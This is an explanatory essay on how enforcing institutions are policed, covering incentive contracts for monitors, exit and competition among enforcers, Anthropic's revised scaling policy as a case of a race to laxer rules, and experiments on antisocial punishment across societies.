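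In a variant with several guards, the threat is milder. If one guard fails, production stops for one round while the others punish him, and then cooperation resumes. Guards can also form a hierarchy, in which each level punishes the one below and only the top level depends on the threat of a general collapse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider this closer to modern law enforcement, where one lazy police officer does not cause society to collapse. In both variants, the producers must still be willing to stop cooperating if the guards protect each other.

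### Testing the monitor

Often only the monitor knows whether he did his job. An airport inspector who reports that a suitcase is harmless may not have checked it. The economist David Rahman starts with the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check the till against the bills. If she pays him for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

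*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring. For example, Ann employs Bob to check the till, and some nights she secretly takes money from it. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn him his wage.

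The same method works for a monitor who watches a worker. The employer secretly asks the worker to shirk from time to time and pays the monitor for saying correctly whether the worker worked. Suppose these requests come 10 per cent of the time, watching costs the monitor 1, and he earns R for each correct report. If he watches, he gets R − 1. If he doesn't watch and always reports that the worker worked, he is right 90 per cent of the time and gets 0.9R on average. He will watch only if R is at least 10. If the requests came 1 per cent of the time, R would have to be at least 100.

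Rahman found a cheaper contract. It pays 10 for correctly reporting that the worker shirked, but only about 1.11 for correctly reporting that he worked. A monitor who watches then earns 2 on average, and watching costs him 1, which leaves him 1. One who always gives the same answer also earns 1 on average, whichever answer he picks, so watching is no worse than guessing. The employer pays an average of 2 per report instead of 10, but also loses the work the worker would have done during the tests.

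Many organizations already use tests like this. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. In New York, internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in with all the money.

The employer might also cheat, for example by lying about which reports were tests. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed in 1972 that the monitor should own the business, so that nobody needs to watch him. Rahman objected that an owner who pays the wages himself gains by denying that anyone worked. In one version of Rahman's contract, two workers and a monitor make all the payments to each other, so the employer neither gains nor loses money and has no financial reason to lie.

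Rahman admits that his contract is vulnerable to collusion. The worker can tell the monitor what the employer asked him to do, and then both can collect their pay without any effort. Rahman shows that different payments can remove the worker's reason to volunteer this information, but the monitor can still buy it. In the example, the information saves the monitor the cost of watching, so he would pay up to 1 for it. Strulovici adds that the employer and the worker could make a corrupt deal.

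A worker may also threaten the monitor instead of paying him. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) analyse a game between an employer, a worker and a monitor in which this is the main danger. If the employer intervenes only when the monitor makes a report, the worker can tell from the intervention that the monitor reported something, and can retaliate. The employer could make this harder by sometimes intervening without a report.

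Secret tests also do little about mistakes that the employer and the monitor share. The employer can test only for offences she has thought of. An inspector who knows what a bomb looks like will pass every test with images of bombs, even if smugglers have switched to something that neither he nor his employer would recognize.

### A public standard for judging a ruler

In all of these arrangements, people have to notice misconduct and agree that it is misconduct. Subjects who could do this together would be a powerful check on a ruler, but Hobbes expected them to disagree. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treated this as a coordination problem. A ruler needs some support to stay in power, and he can abuse one of two groups of citizens as long as the other doesn't resist. If both groups resist whenever he abuses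 either, he has to stop. But each will resist only if it expects the other to do so, and they may disagree about what counts as abuse. A constitution can help by stating publicly which acts both should resist.

Weingast's main historical example was England in the 1680s. The Crown attacked one of the two main political parties, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. When James II then turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined forces and removed him. The Bill of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch may not do, so that both parties could recognize a future violation.

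The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in each round the ruler can take 3 from either the farmers or the merchants, chosen at random. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both resist. When he takes from the farmers, the merchants gain nothing immediately by helping them. But if the groups stop helping each other, the merchants lose an average of 1.5 in every later round. Helping is therefore worthwhile if 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.4.

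The ruler can also try to bribe the merchants to stand aside. When δ = 0.5, a bribe of more than 0.5 is enough, and he can afford it out of the 3 he takes from the farmers. When δ = 0.75, he would have to pay more than 3.5, which exceeds his gain. He could instead promise the merchants permanent safety, but nothing would make him keep that promise once the two groups stopped helping each other, as the Tories discovered under James II.

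### Agreeing on what counts as an offence

Gillian Hadfield and Weingast (2012) developed the idea of a shared standard in *What is Law?*, which argues that ordinary people can deter wrongdoing by punishing it together. Their model has no ruler or police. Two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can sometimes save money by delivering less than he promised. The buyers can respond by boycotting him for one round.

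For example, suppose each buyer pays 10 for goods that cost the seller 4 to deliver, and δ = 0.5. The seller saves 4 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer boycotts him, he loses a profit of 6 in the next round, which is worth 3 now, so cheating is profitable. If both buyers boycott him, he loses 12 in the next round, which is worth 6 now and is more than he saved.

But the buyers may not agree about what the seller did. If a storm delays the goods by two days, one buyer may call the delay a breach of contract and the other may call it bad luck. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add an institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to punish. Village elders or a merchants' guild could do this. The buyer whom the seller did not cheat gives up a useful purchase when she joins the boycott. She joins to show that she still supports joint punishment, because she may need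 it herself one day.

She will do this only if she expects the standard to protect her as well. Hadfield and Weingast use this condition to explain several features that people associate with the rule of law. The rules have to be general and impersonal, so that each buyer can expect to benefit from them. They have to be stable, so that a buyer who helps enforce them today can expect the same rules to apply later. The process also has to be open, so that people with unusual needs can get their complaints recognized.

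In later work, Hadfield and Weingast complained that most accounts of the rule of law assume either an authority that can impose penalties or people who like to obey the law. The first assumption doesn't solve the guardian regress, and the second doesn't explain where such people come from. Econlib's summary of another of their papers reports their view that even a government needs a good deal of private enforcement to sustain law. If so, the sovereign depends on the cooperation that Hobbes expected him to create.

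However, the institution that sets the standard can also be captured. It has no soldiers, but its rulings determine whom everyone else punishes, so a seller might bribe the elders to call his conduct acceptable. The buyers can ignore a corrupt ruling, but then they are back to their original problem, because they have to agree on which rulings are corrupt. A shared standard also makes buyers more likely to make the same mistakes. If the elders condemn an honest seller, both buyers boycott him, even though one of them might have judged him correctly alone.

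A one-round boycott is a more credible threat than ending all cooperation permanently, because the punishers give up much less. But in Hadfield and Weingast's model both buyers have to take part, and if one fails even once, the other concludes that joint punishment no longer works. A larger group's boycott could work without a few members, but each member would then be more tempted to leave it to the others.

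Resisting a ruler is usually more dangerous than boycotting a seller, and the ruler can also choose how much to take. Suppose the ruler in the example of the farmers and merchants takes 0.5 at a time instead of 3. The group he leaves alone would then lose an average of only 0.25 per round if the two groups stopped helping each other. It still loses 1 by resisting, so it will help the other group only if δ is at least 0.8, even if everyone agrees that the ruler has broken the rules.

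## The case that exit and competition keep institutions honest

Resisting a ruler works only if many people do it together, but an unhappy customer can leave a firm without anyone else's help and at little risk. If enforcing institutions had to compete for members as firms compete for customers, they might not need a higher authority to police them, because bad ones would lose their income.

### Agencies that can lose their customers

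In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1995) imagined a society in which people buy policing and law from private firms. Protection agencies agree in advance which court will settle disputes between their clients. The courts are funded by fees, so a court that sold its verdicts would soon have no customers.

Friedman thought police officers take bribes partly because their superiors lose nothing by it. If a police chief lets his officers ignore thieves, the higher crime rate might persuade voters to give him a bigger budget. A private agency that protects people badly, however, has to charge less. If its customers lose $10 a year more to thieves than a rival's customers do, they will stay only if the agency is at least $10 a year cheaper. The agency should therefore refuse any bribe smaller than the value of the stolen goods, and a thief has no reason to offer more than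 that.

He compared this to a world where everyone lives in a mobile home and speaks the same language. If the president of France announced new military taxes and conscription there, the population would be gone by the next morning. Real people cannot change countries so easily, but they could change protection agencies without moving house.

The agencies might also combine to form a government, as Cowen feared. Friedman considered this a serious danger if there were only two or three, but he guessed the number would be closer to 10,000, because police forces that serve a million people already seem too big to be efficient. He admitted that in the end only an armed population could stop such a takeover. He also thought that soldiers' own sense of what is right does the most to prevent military coups today.

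The example of the five neighbours shows a gap in Friedman's argument about bribes. One neighbour gains 6 by holding back her contribution, so she would pay the guard up to 6 to ignore it. The other four lose 4 each, or 16 in total, so by Friedman's reasoning the guard should turn her down. But the worst the neighbours can do to him is stop paying. Even if their fees of 1 each were pure profit, losing all five from the next round onwards would cost him only 5 in present value when δ = 0.5. A bribe between 5 and 6 therefore leaves both the guard and the neighbour who bribes him better off.

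Competition makes this worse. If a rival forces the fee down to 0.50, the guard has only 2.50 to lose, so any larger bribe is enough. Friedman mentions agencies that insure their customers against theft. Insurance would remove the temptation here, since the guard would owe the other four neighbours 16, but only if someone could make him pay.

### Choosing a town

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout applied a similar idea to local government. Other economists had argued that no market can reveal how much people want to spend on public goods, because each person does best by understating how much she values them and hoping that others will pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal their preferences for local services when they choose where to live. A family that cares about schools will move to a town that spends a lot on them. If lifeguards win higher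 wages, taxes rise in towns with beaches, and residents who never swim may leave.

Each town in this model has a fixed pattern of taxes and services and does not try to adapt to what people want. Towns whose pattern suits enough people attract residents. This is a form of second-order selection, and it can produce good results without well-meaning officials.

However, the model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that they live on dividends, so they do not have to stay near a job. Each town is assumed to have an ideal size and to try to reach or maintain it, and nothing one town does is assumed to help or harm the residents of another.

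Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a small group of informed movers can create enough competition to benefit everyone. This depends on the movers wanting the same things as other residents. A town that competes for wealthy families may neglect services that only its poorer residents use.

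### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of exit and its alternative, voice, in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving an organization or no longer buying its products. Voice means trying to change it from within, for example by complaining or voting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though they had to compete with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The railways could survive the lost revenue because the government covered it. An enforcing institution could decay in the same way if the members who care most about honest enforcement leave first.

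In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had underrated voice in some situations. He had assumed that loyalty was generally the only thing that made exit hard, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. But the effort of taking part can itself benefit the people who make it.

### Records that users can take with them

Leaving is harder for someone who has built up a reputation. A seller with 500 good reviews on one online marketplace starts with none on any other, so she may stay even if a rival marketplace charges less.

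*Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2018) studies this problem for ledgers, which record things like payments and ownership. The operator of a central ledger can charge high fees because nobody else has the records. People with a lot recorded there are reluctant to leave, and people with little at stake stay because the others do.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, usually in public. Anyone who dislikes its rules can copy the record and continue it under different ones, as some Ethereum users did after a theft in 2016. In Abadi and Brunnermeier's model, this kind of copying eliminates the original operator's rents, or extra profits. Users keep their records whichever version they choose, so the old version has no advantage over a new one.

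Users with this freedom may split into too many groups, making each ledger less useful because fewer people share it. Arruñada and Garicano (2018) describe a similar trade-off in *Blockchain*. The ability to split protects members against hold-up, in which a platform worsens its terms once people depend on it, but it also makes it harder for members to coordinate on changes.

Portable records also take away a central operator's main reason to be honest, the fear of losing future profits, as with the neighbours' underpaid guard. Many public blockchains deal with this problem by requiring anyone who adds to the ledger to do expensive computation first. Writers earn a reward only if others accept their entries, so a dishonest writer risks spending that money for nothing. Abadi and Brunnermeier conclude that no ledger can be fully correct, decentralized and cost-efficient at the same time.

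A ledger costs less to maintain when only a group of known writers can update it. The risk of losing their profits gives these writers a reason to be honest, but they can also collude to stop a rival version of the ledger from surviving. For exit to work, users therefore need rivals that do not collude, as well as records they can take with them.

Copying a ledger also does not enforce what is written in it. A house buyer needs someone to evict an occupant who refuses to leave, whichever ledger contains the deed. Abadi and Brunnermeier think a central intermediary often has better incentives to enforce ownership, because users can abandon it if it fails to do so, which would destroy its future profits.

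### Who does the choosing

Competition rewards institutions for pleasing whoever chooses among them. People who benefit from enforcement have a reason to choose an institution that enforces rules well, but a firm that can choose its own regulator may prefer one that enforces them badly.

Friedman considered an extreme version of this objection, in which murderers set up an agency whose courts permit murder. He replied that other agencies would not accept those courts, so the murderers would have to fight everyone else. Thieves would have a similar problem. Stolen goods are usually worth more to their owner than to the thief, so victims would pay more for protection than thieves would pay to defeat it.

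In Friedman's system, the law depends on how much each side is willing to pay. Suppose one agency's customers would pay 20,000 dollars a year to have the death penalty, and another agency's customers would pay 40,000 to avoid it. The second agency can pay the first 30,000 a year to accept a court that does not impose the death penalty, and each side comes out 10,000 ahead.

Being able to change agencies protects victims only if they know who is harming them and can act together. Suppose a factory saves $5,000 by dumping waste in a river, which costs 10,000 people downstream $1 each. Together they lose twice what the factory saves, but none of them would bother to change agencies over $1.

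Caplan and Stringham argue in *Privatizing the Adjudication of Disputes* that tribunals have to serve their customers well when the parties can choose between them. They cite a survey of 1,000 of the largest US corporations, in which 79 per cent had used arbitration for commercial disputes in the previous three years. The timing of the choice also matters, because two companies that choose an arbitrator before they know who will break the contract both have a reason to want a fair one.

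But when a bank writes an arbitration clause into its credit card agreements, the bank chooses the arbitrator, who depends on it for future business. Caplan and Stringham took their figure from a paper by the National Arbitration Forum, a company that handled many such cases. The company agreed to stop arbitrating consumer disputes in 2009, after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding its ties to debt collectors. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when the companies they rate pay them.

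Governments can also compete for the firms they regulate, which economists call regulatory competition. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, calls Tiebout's article arguably the main intellectual foundation for the idea that countries should compete on tax. But a company that shifts its profits to a low-tax country can keep using the roads and courts of the country where it operates. Tiebout excluded such cases from his model by assuming that communities do not affect each other.

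American corporate law is a long-running example. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. Large companies preferred New Jersey until it tightened its laws in 1913, and many then moved to Delaware. The law professor William Cary argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that states were in a "race for the bottom", attracting companies by favouring managers over shareholders.

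Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors have a choice as well. If Delaware let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers would find it harder to raise money. His argument is plausible for investors, who can refuse to buy the shares, but their choice doesn't protect people who never deal with the company, such as those who live downstream of its factory.

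### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company that writes its own safety rules can change them without moving to another regulator. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level.

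Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this unilateral pledge. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's explanation resembles Cary's race. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

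Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had argued for the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. He also addressed the worry that the change signals a willingness to be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

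Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he treated this as a question of trust. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and claimed he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had called it that beforehand.

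Anthropic's account of its own motives is weak evidence that competition forced the change, because a company that simply found the pledge inconvenient could give the same reasons. Customers could in principle have punished it by leaving, but they buy AI models mainly for what the models can do, and a dangerous model could harm many people who are not customers. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated 8 July 2026, is the fourth revision since February and still contains the recommendations for the industry and the appendix on competitors.

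### Minimum standards and collective choice

A minimum standard can stop a race to laxer rules while letting institutions compete above it. A government can apply the standard to everyone who sells in its territory, wherever they are based. The European Union's AI Act, for example, also covers foreign developers who put their models on the European market. Voluntary policies can help prepare such laws. According to GovAI, safety frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the EU act and for AI laws in California and New York.

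A minimum standard needs an enforcer that firms cannot escape by choosing a laxer one, so exit cannot be the main check on that enforcer. This brings back the regress in which every guardian needs another guardian, although the job is narrower than the one Hobbes had in mind. Hanson's proposal for private law also relies on an enforcer that firms cannot escape, in this case a central antitrust power.

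Members can also choose an institution together instead of one at a time. A neighbour choosing alone may leave for the unguarded group next door, although participants in one laboratory experiment gradually moved to the group with punishment. If the neighbours vote on whether all of them should have a guard, they should all vote for it, because each earns 9 with a guard and would get 0 without one once everyone held back.

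A vote binds the people who lose it, so someone has to be able to make them comply. Friedman described a way for a group to decide without this compulsion. An entrepreneur who wants to build a dam asks each farmer in the valley to sign a contract to pay a share of the cost. The contract takes effect only if every farmer signs. A farmer who refuses cannot benefit from the others' payments, because the dam will not be built.

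Friedman saw that this arrangement is fragile. The entrepreneur has to estimate what the dam is worth to each farmer, and one mistake can make the project fail. Rice growers may have no use for flood control, so other farmers will pretend they want to grow rice to pay less. If the five neighbours signed a similar contract to hire their guard, they would also need someone to enforce it, because each would still be tempted not to pay.

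## The case that punishment helps only where civic norms already support it

The neighbours' contract would need less enforcement if each neighbour felt ashamed not to pay. Some economists think the same is true of enforcement in general, and that punishment improves matters only where most people already share norms that support it. A norm here is a shared view about how people should behave and what others may do to those who don't.

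David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that government rests on opinion, because the governed outnumber their rulers and so always have force on their side. Even a Roman emperor who drove his subjects like animals had to win over his own guards. This suggests another way to stop the guardian regress, since guards who think it shameful to take bribes may restrain themselves and each other without anyone above them. But if they think bribes are normal, they will protect each other's corruption.

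On this view, an institution amplifies the norms of the people who use it, so the same penalty can raise cooperation in one place and destroy it in another. Punishment can also strengthen harmful norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of cultures where people punish others for breaking norms of sexual purity.

### Offences that nobody reports

The police can't watch everyone, so they depend on other people to report offences. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite 2014 data on fraud in which tips led to 42.2 per cent of initial detections and law enforcement agencies accounted for only 2.2 per cent.

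In the model, each person chooses a level of some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then deals with a randomly chosen partner. The law sets a maximum level. People have their own preferred levels, but they also want to match their partner's. For example, two firms can hide a sale more easily if both leave it off their books. A law-abiding person will report a partner who breaks the law, because the authorities then force his behaviour down to the legal limit, which harms her less and brings his behaviour closer to hers. Law-breakers don't report their partners, since an investigation would expose them too.

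Each extra law-breaker therefore makes breaking the law safer for everyone else. In an invented example, a trader gains 4 by evading tax if her partner keeps quiet and loses 10 if her partner reports her. If a share p of traders obey the law, she can expect 4(1 − p) − 10p from evasion, which is positive only if p is below about 29 per cent. When everyone else obeys, she should too. But if only 20 per cent of traders obey regardless of what others do, and all the rest evade tax, each evader can expect to gain 1.2 and has no reason to stop.

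A fine above 16 would end this, because evasion would no longer pay even if only that 20 per cent reported it. Relaxing the law might also work. If 30 per cent of traders would obey a looser law whatever the others did, the rest would do better to obey it also. In Acemoglu and Jackson's full model, too, loosening the law slightly can sometimes improve behaviour a lot.

The model also implies that a bad law can weaken good ones. If strict drug laws turn much of a neighbourhood into law-breakers, those people will be reluctant to report thefts or gangs. Reporting is also less effective where offenders mostly deal with each other, as smugglers do.

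Acemoglu and Jackson argue that a law-breaker who tries to buy his partner's silence may be unable to hold her to the bargain. Bribes face the same obstacle in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

Acemoglu and Jackson's model leaves out retaliation against whistle-blowers. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models colleagues in Britain's National Health Service who can support a whistle-blower or abandon her. If enough of the blame would fall on the colleagues, none of them supports her. Legal protection for the whistle-blower's job doesn't change this, because it doesn't protect the colleagues.

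Acemoglu and Jackson give several examples of laws that conflicted with norms. Many British laws went unenforced in the colonies because they contradicted local customs. In Russia after communism, people avoided the courts partly because their own businesses operated outside the law. In 2011, Greeks evaded an estimated 30 per cent of taxes, compared with 7 per cent in the United Kingdom. But Greece also had a much larger shadow economy, so part of the gap may reflect how easily people there could hide their income.

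### The same game in sixteen cities

The effect of norms is easier to isolate when people in different societies face identical rules. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same public goods game for real money. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it.

In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

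In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to 10 deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3 tokens. Players never learned who had punished them.

Students punished free riders about equally across cities, but antisocial punishment varied far more. In some cities it was almost absent, and in others students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders. The table shows average contributions out of 20 for eight of the cities, ordered from least to most antisocial punishment.

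| City | Rank for antisocial punishment (1 = most) | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 16 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 15 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 9 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 8 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Samara | 4 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, but with it, Boston's students contributed almost twice as much as Muscat's. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, with at least weak statistical significance, and made no significant difference in the other five.

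Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions in the rounds with punishment (rank correlation −0.90). They also tended to gain less from having punishment (correlation −0.76).

Herrmann and colleagues then compared the results with two national measures. The first, of civic norms, came from surveys that asked whether tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging can be justified. The second was an index of the rule of law, which covers things like the quality of the police and courts. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms or a weaker rule of law, and each measure still predicted it when the analysis included both. Free riders were also punished more harshly where civic norms were stronger, but their punishment was not clearly related to the rule of law.

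### One round in tokens

A hypothetical round under the same rules shows how antisocial punishment can cancel the benefits of punishment. Three players each contribute all 20 of their tokens, and the fourth contributes nothing. Each player earns 24 from the 60 tokens contributed, and the free rider also keeps her own 20.

Each of the three contributors then pays 2 tokens to assign the free rider 2 points, and she loses 18 tokens in total. In the last row of the table, the free rider also assigns 2 points to each contributor, perhaps because she is angry about an earlier round.

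| | Each contributor earns | The free rider earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The contributors punish the free rider | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| The free rider punishes them too | 16 | 20 | 68 |

If all four members had kept their tokens and nobody had punished, the group would have earned 80. With punishment on both sides, it earns 68, even though three members contributed all their tokens.

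Antisocial punishment also weakens the free rider's reason to reform. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each player earns 32 tokens, so a free rider who expects to end up with 26 should start contributing. But if she expects to lose 6 to antisocial punishment even after contributing everything, she would earn 26 either way.

The experiment suggests that this second effect was important. Punishing low contributors raised their later contributions least in the cities with the most antisocial punishment. However, *Homo homini lupus* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) reports that in 12 of the 16 cities, receiving antisocial punishment was not associated with lower contributions in the following rounds. The exceptions were Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul, none of which is among the three cities with the most antisocial punishment.

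### Do civic norms explain the difference?

Groups within the same city also differed. Herrmann and colleagues found that groups whose average antisocial punishment was one point higher contributed about 2.2 tokens less, or 1.3 tokens less after controlling for differences between cities. National culture can't easily explain a difference between two groups in Athens, so this is fairly good evidence that antisocial punishment and low contributions go together for other reasons.

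The evidence that weak civic norms cause antisocial punishment is thinner. The 16 cities were in 15 countries, so each national measure had at most 15 different values. The statistical tests treated about 280 groups as independent, which makes a pattern across so few countries look more certain than it is.

Antisocial punishment was also more common in collectivist countries, where people deal mostly with members of close-knit social networks. Students there may have seen the strangers in their group as outsiders. Because many national traits are correlated and there are so few countries, it is hard to tell this explanation from one based on civic norms or the rule of law.

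The students were similar in age and class background, which made the cities easier to compare. But the national measures describe the views of average residents, which may differ from those of undergraduates from richer families.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* suggests that low cooperation in some societies may be a result of antisocial punishment and not its cause. The paper describes an experiment that varied how many people cooperated, and more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. Across countries the pattern is the opposite, with more antisocial punishment where cooperation is lower.

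### Revenge

People may also punish high contributors out of revenge. A free rider who loses tokens doesn't know who punished her, but she has good reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues found that players did more antisocial punishment after being punished more in the previous round. The pattern was highly significant in seven cities and weaker or absent in the rest.

Other experiments let players punish those who had punished them, which economists call counter-punishment. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis found that players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

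Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) also let players punish those who had not punished a free rider. This raised contributions a little, but revenge lowered them by more. Fining second-order free riders can keep a punishment fund going when the fines are automatic, but these results suggest it is riskier when angry people decide whom to fine.

If revenge causes most antisocial punishment, the differences between cities should shrink when people play only once. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, tested this in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. Antisocial punishment was similar in all four countries, and so was people's willingness to cooperate if others did. The main difference was that Americans and Britons expected others to contribute more, so they contributed more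 themselves. They were also more likely to expect others to punish free riding.

This supports a version of the case for norms that rests on expectations rather than values. For punishment to work, people in Morocco and Turkey may need only a reason to expect others to cooperate. An expectation of free riding can also sustain itself, because people who hold it have less reason to contribute.

But other experiments found differences between countries that revenge doesn't easily explain. Weber and colleagues mention earlier one-shot games in which antisocial punishment occurred in Russia but was negligible in Switzerland. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, players could pay to harm a partner who had the chance to steal from them. Players in India were about ten times as likely as Americans to punish a partner who had stolen nothing.

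Unreliable punishment can also lead people to punish cooperators, without any difference in culture. In the online experiments in *The cost of noise*, players punished more when the effects of punishment were random, but much of the increase fell on cooperators, and contributions did not rise. If this also happens outside experiments, courts that punish erratically may weaken civic norms. This would help explain why antisocial punishment is more common where the rule of law is weak.

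### Why punishing cooperators can pay

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is a way to compete for status. Someone who pays 1 token to remove 3 from a high contributor becomes poorer but gains 2 tokens relative to her target. Sylwester and colleagues describe a Swiss study in which antisocial punishment disappeared when the punisher paid as much as the target lost. In another study, with Dutch speakers, it declined as its relative price rose, but it still made up 13 per cent of all punishment when the punisher paid three times as much as the target lost. Status doesn't seem to explain those cases, because the punisher fell further behind her target.

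Evolutionary models suggest another reason. In an optional public goods game, players can contribute, free ride, or stay out as "loners" and take a small fixed payoff. In earlier models, players could punish only free riders, and punishment helped cooperation spread. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, allowed every type of player to punish every other type. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured a good deal of antisocial punishment.

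*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) explains that most antisocial punishers in this model are loners. A group of cooperators earns more than a group of loners, so cooperators would normally replace them, but loners can prevent this by punishing cooperators. The paper compares these loners to citizens who don't defend democratic institutions and who penalize those who do.

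Later models gave more hopeful results. Julián García and Arne Traulsen found in 2012 that cooperation can evolve if free riders can punish cooperators but loners can't. Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc reported in 2017 that antisocial punishers also suffer from second-order free riding, so antisocial punishment can disappear by itself.

These models show that antisocial punishment can spread without cultural approval. They don't explain why it is much more common in Muscat than in Boston, unless people in the two cities face different incentives in daily life.

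### What people think punishment is for

If some cultures approved of punishing cooperators, people there should say so when asked. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (2021) reports a survey in which 22,863 people rated ten situations, such as someone taking too much of a shared resource or listening to music through headphones at a funeral. They also rated possible responses, including an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person and doing nothing.

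In almost every country surveyed, people considered an angry remark or gossip a less appropriate response to behaviour they found acceptable. Antisocial punishment is therefore unlikely to reflect an openly accepted norm that good conduct deserves punishment. Students in Athens and Muscat may have been acting on anger or suspicion that they would not defend in a survey. However, the survey asked about imaginary events and used convenience samples, so respondents may not be typical of their countries.

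People in different countries disagreed about how to respond to bad behaviour. An angry remark was the highest-rated response in 26 countries, and doing nothing was rated highest in the other 31. Where people were more accepting of physical confrontation or ostracism, they tended to think less of gossip, which was more acceptable in richer countries. The rating method exaggerated this contrast somewhat.

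These differences could affect which institutions people will support. A rating site is a formal system of gossip, so people may accept it more readily in countries where gossip is respectable. An institution that asks members to confront or shun an offender may get more support in other countries.

### When the rules matter more than the players

Punishment can also have opposite effects on similar people. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran games with 7,100 online participants. They varied 14 features, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat, and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment.

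On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the available money, but its cost left groups poorer overall. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does, average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set of games, which repeated each version several times, they fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

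The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one version from the second set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81, and in another it reduced them from 0.72 to 0.40. The researchers asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the results, and neither group did much better than someone who gave the same average figure every time.

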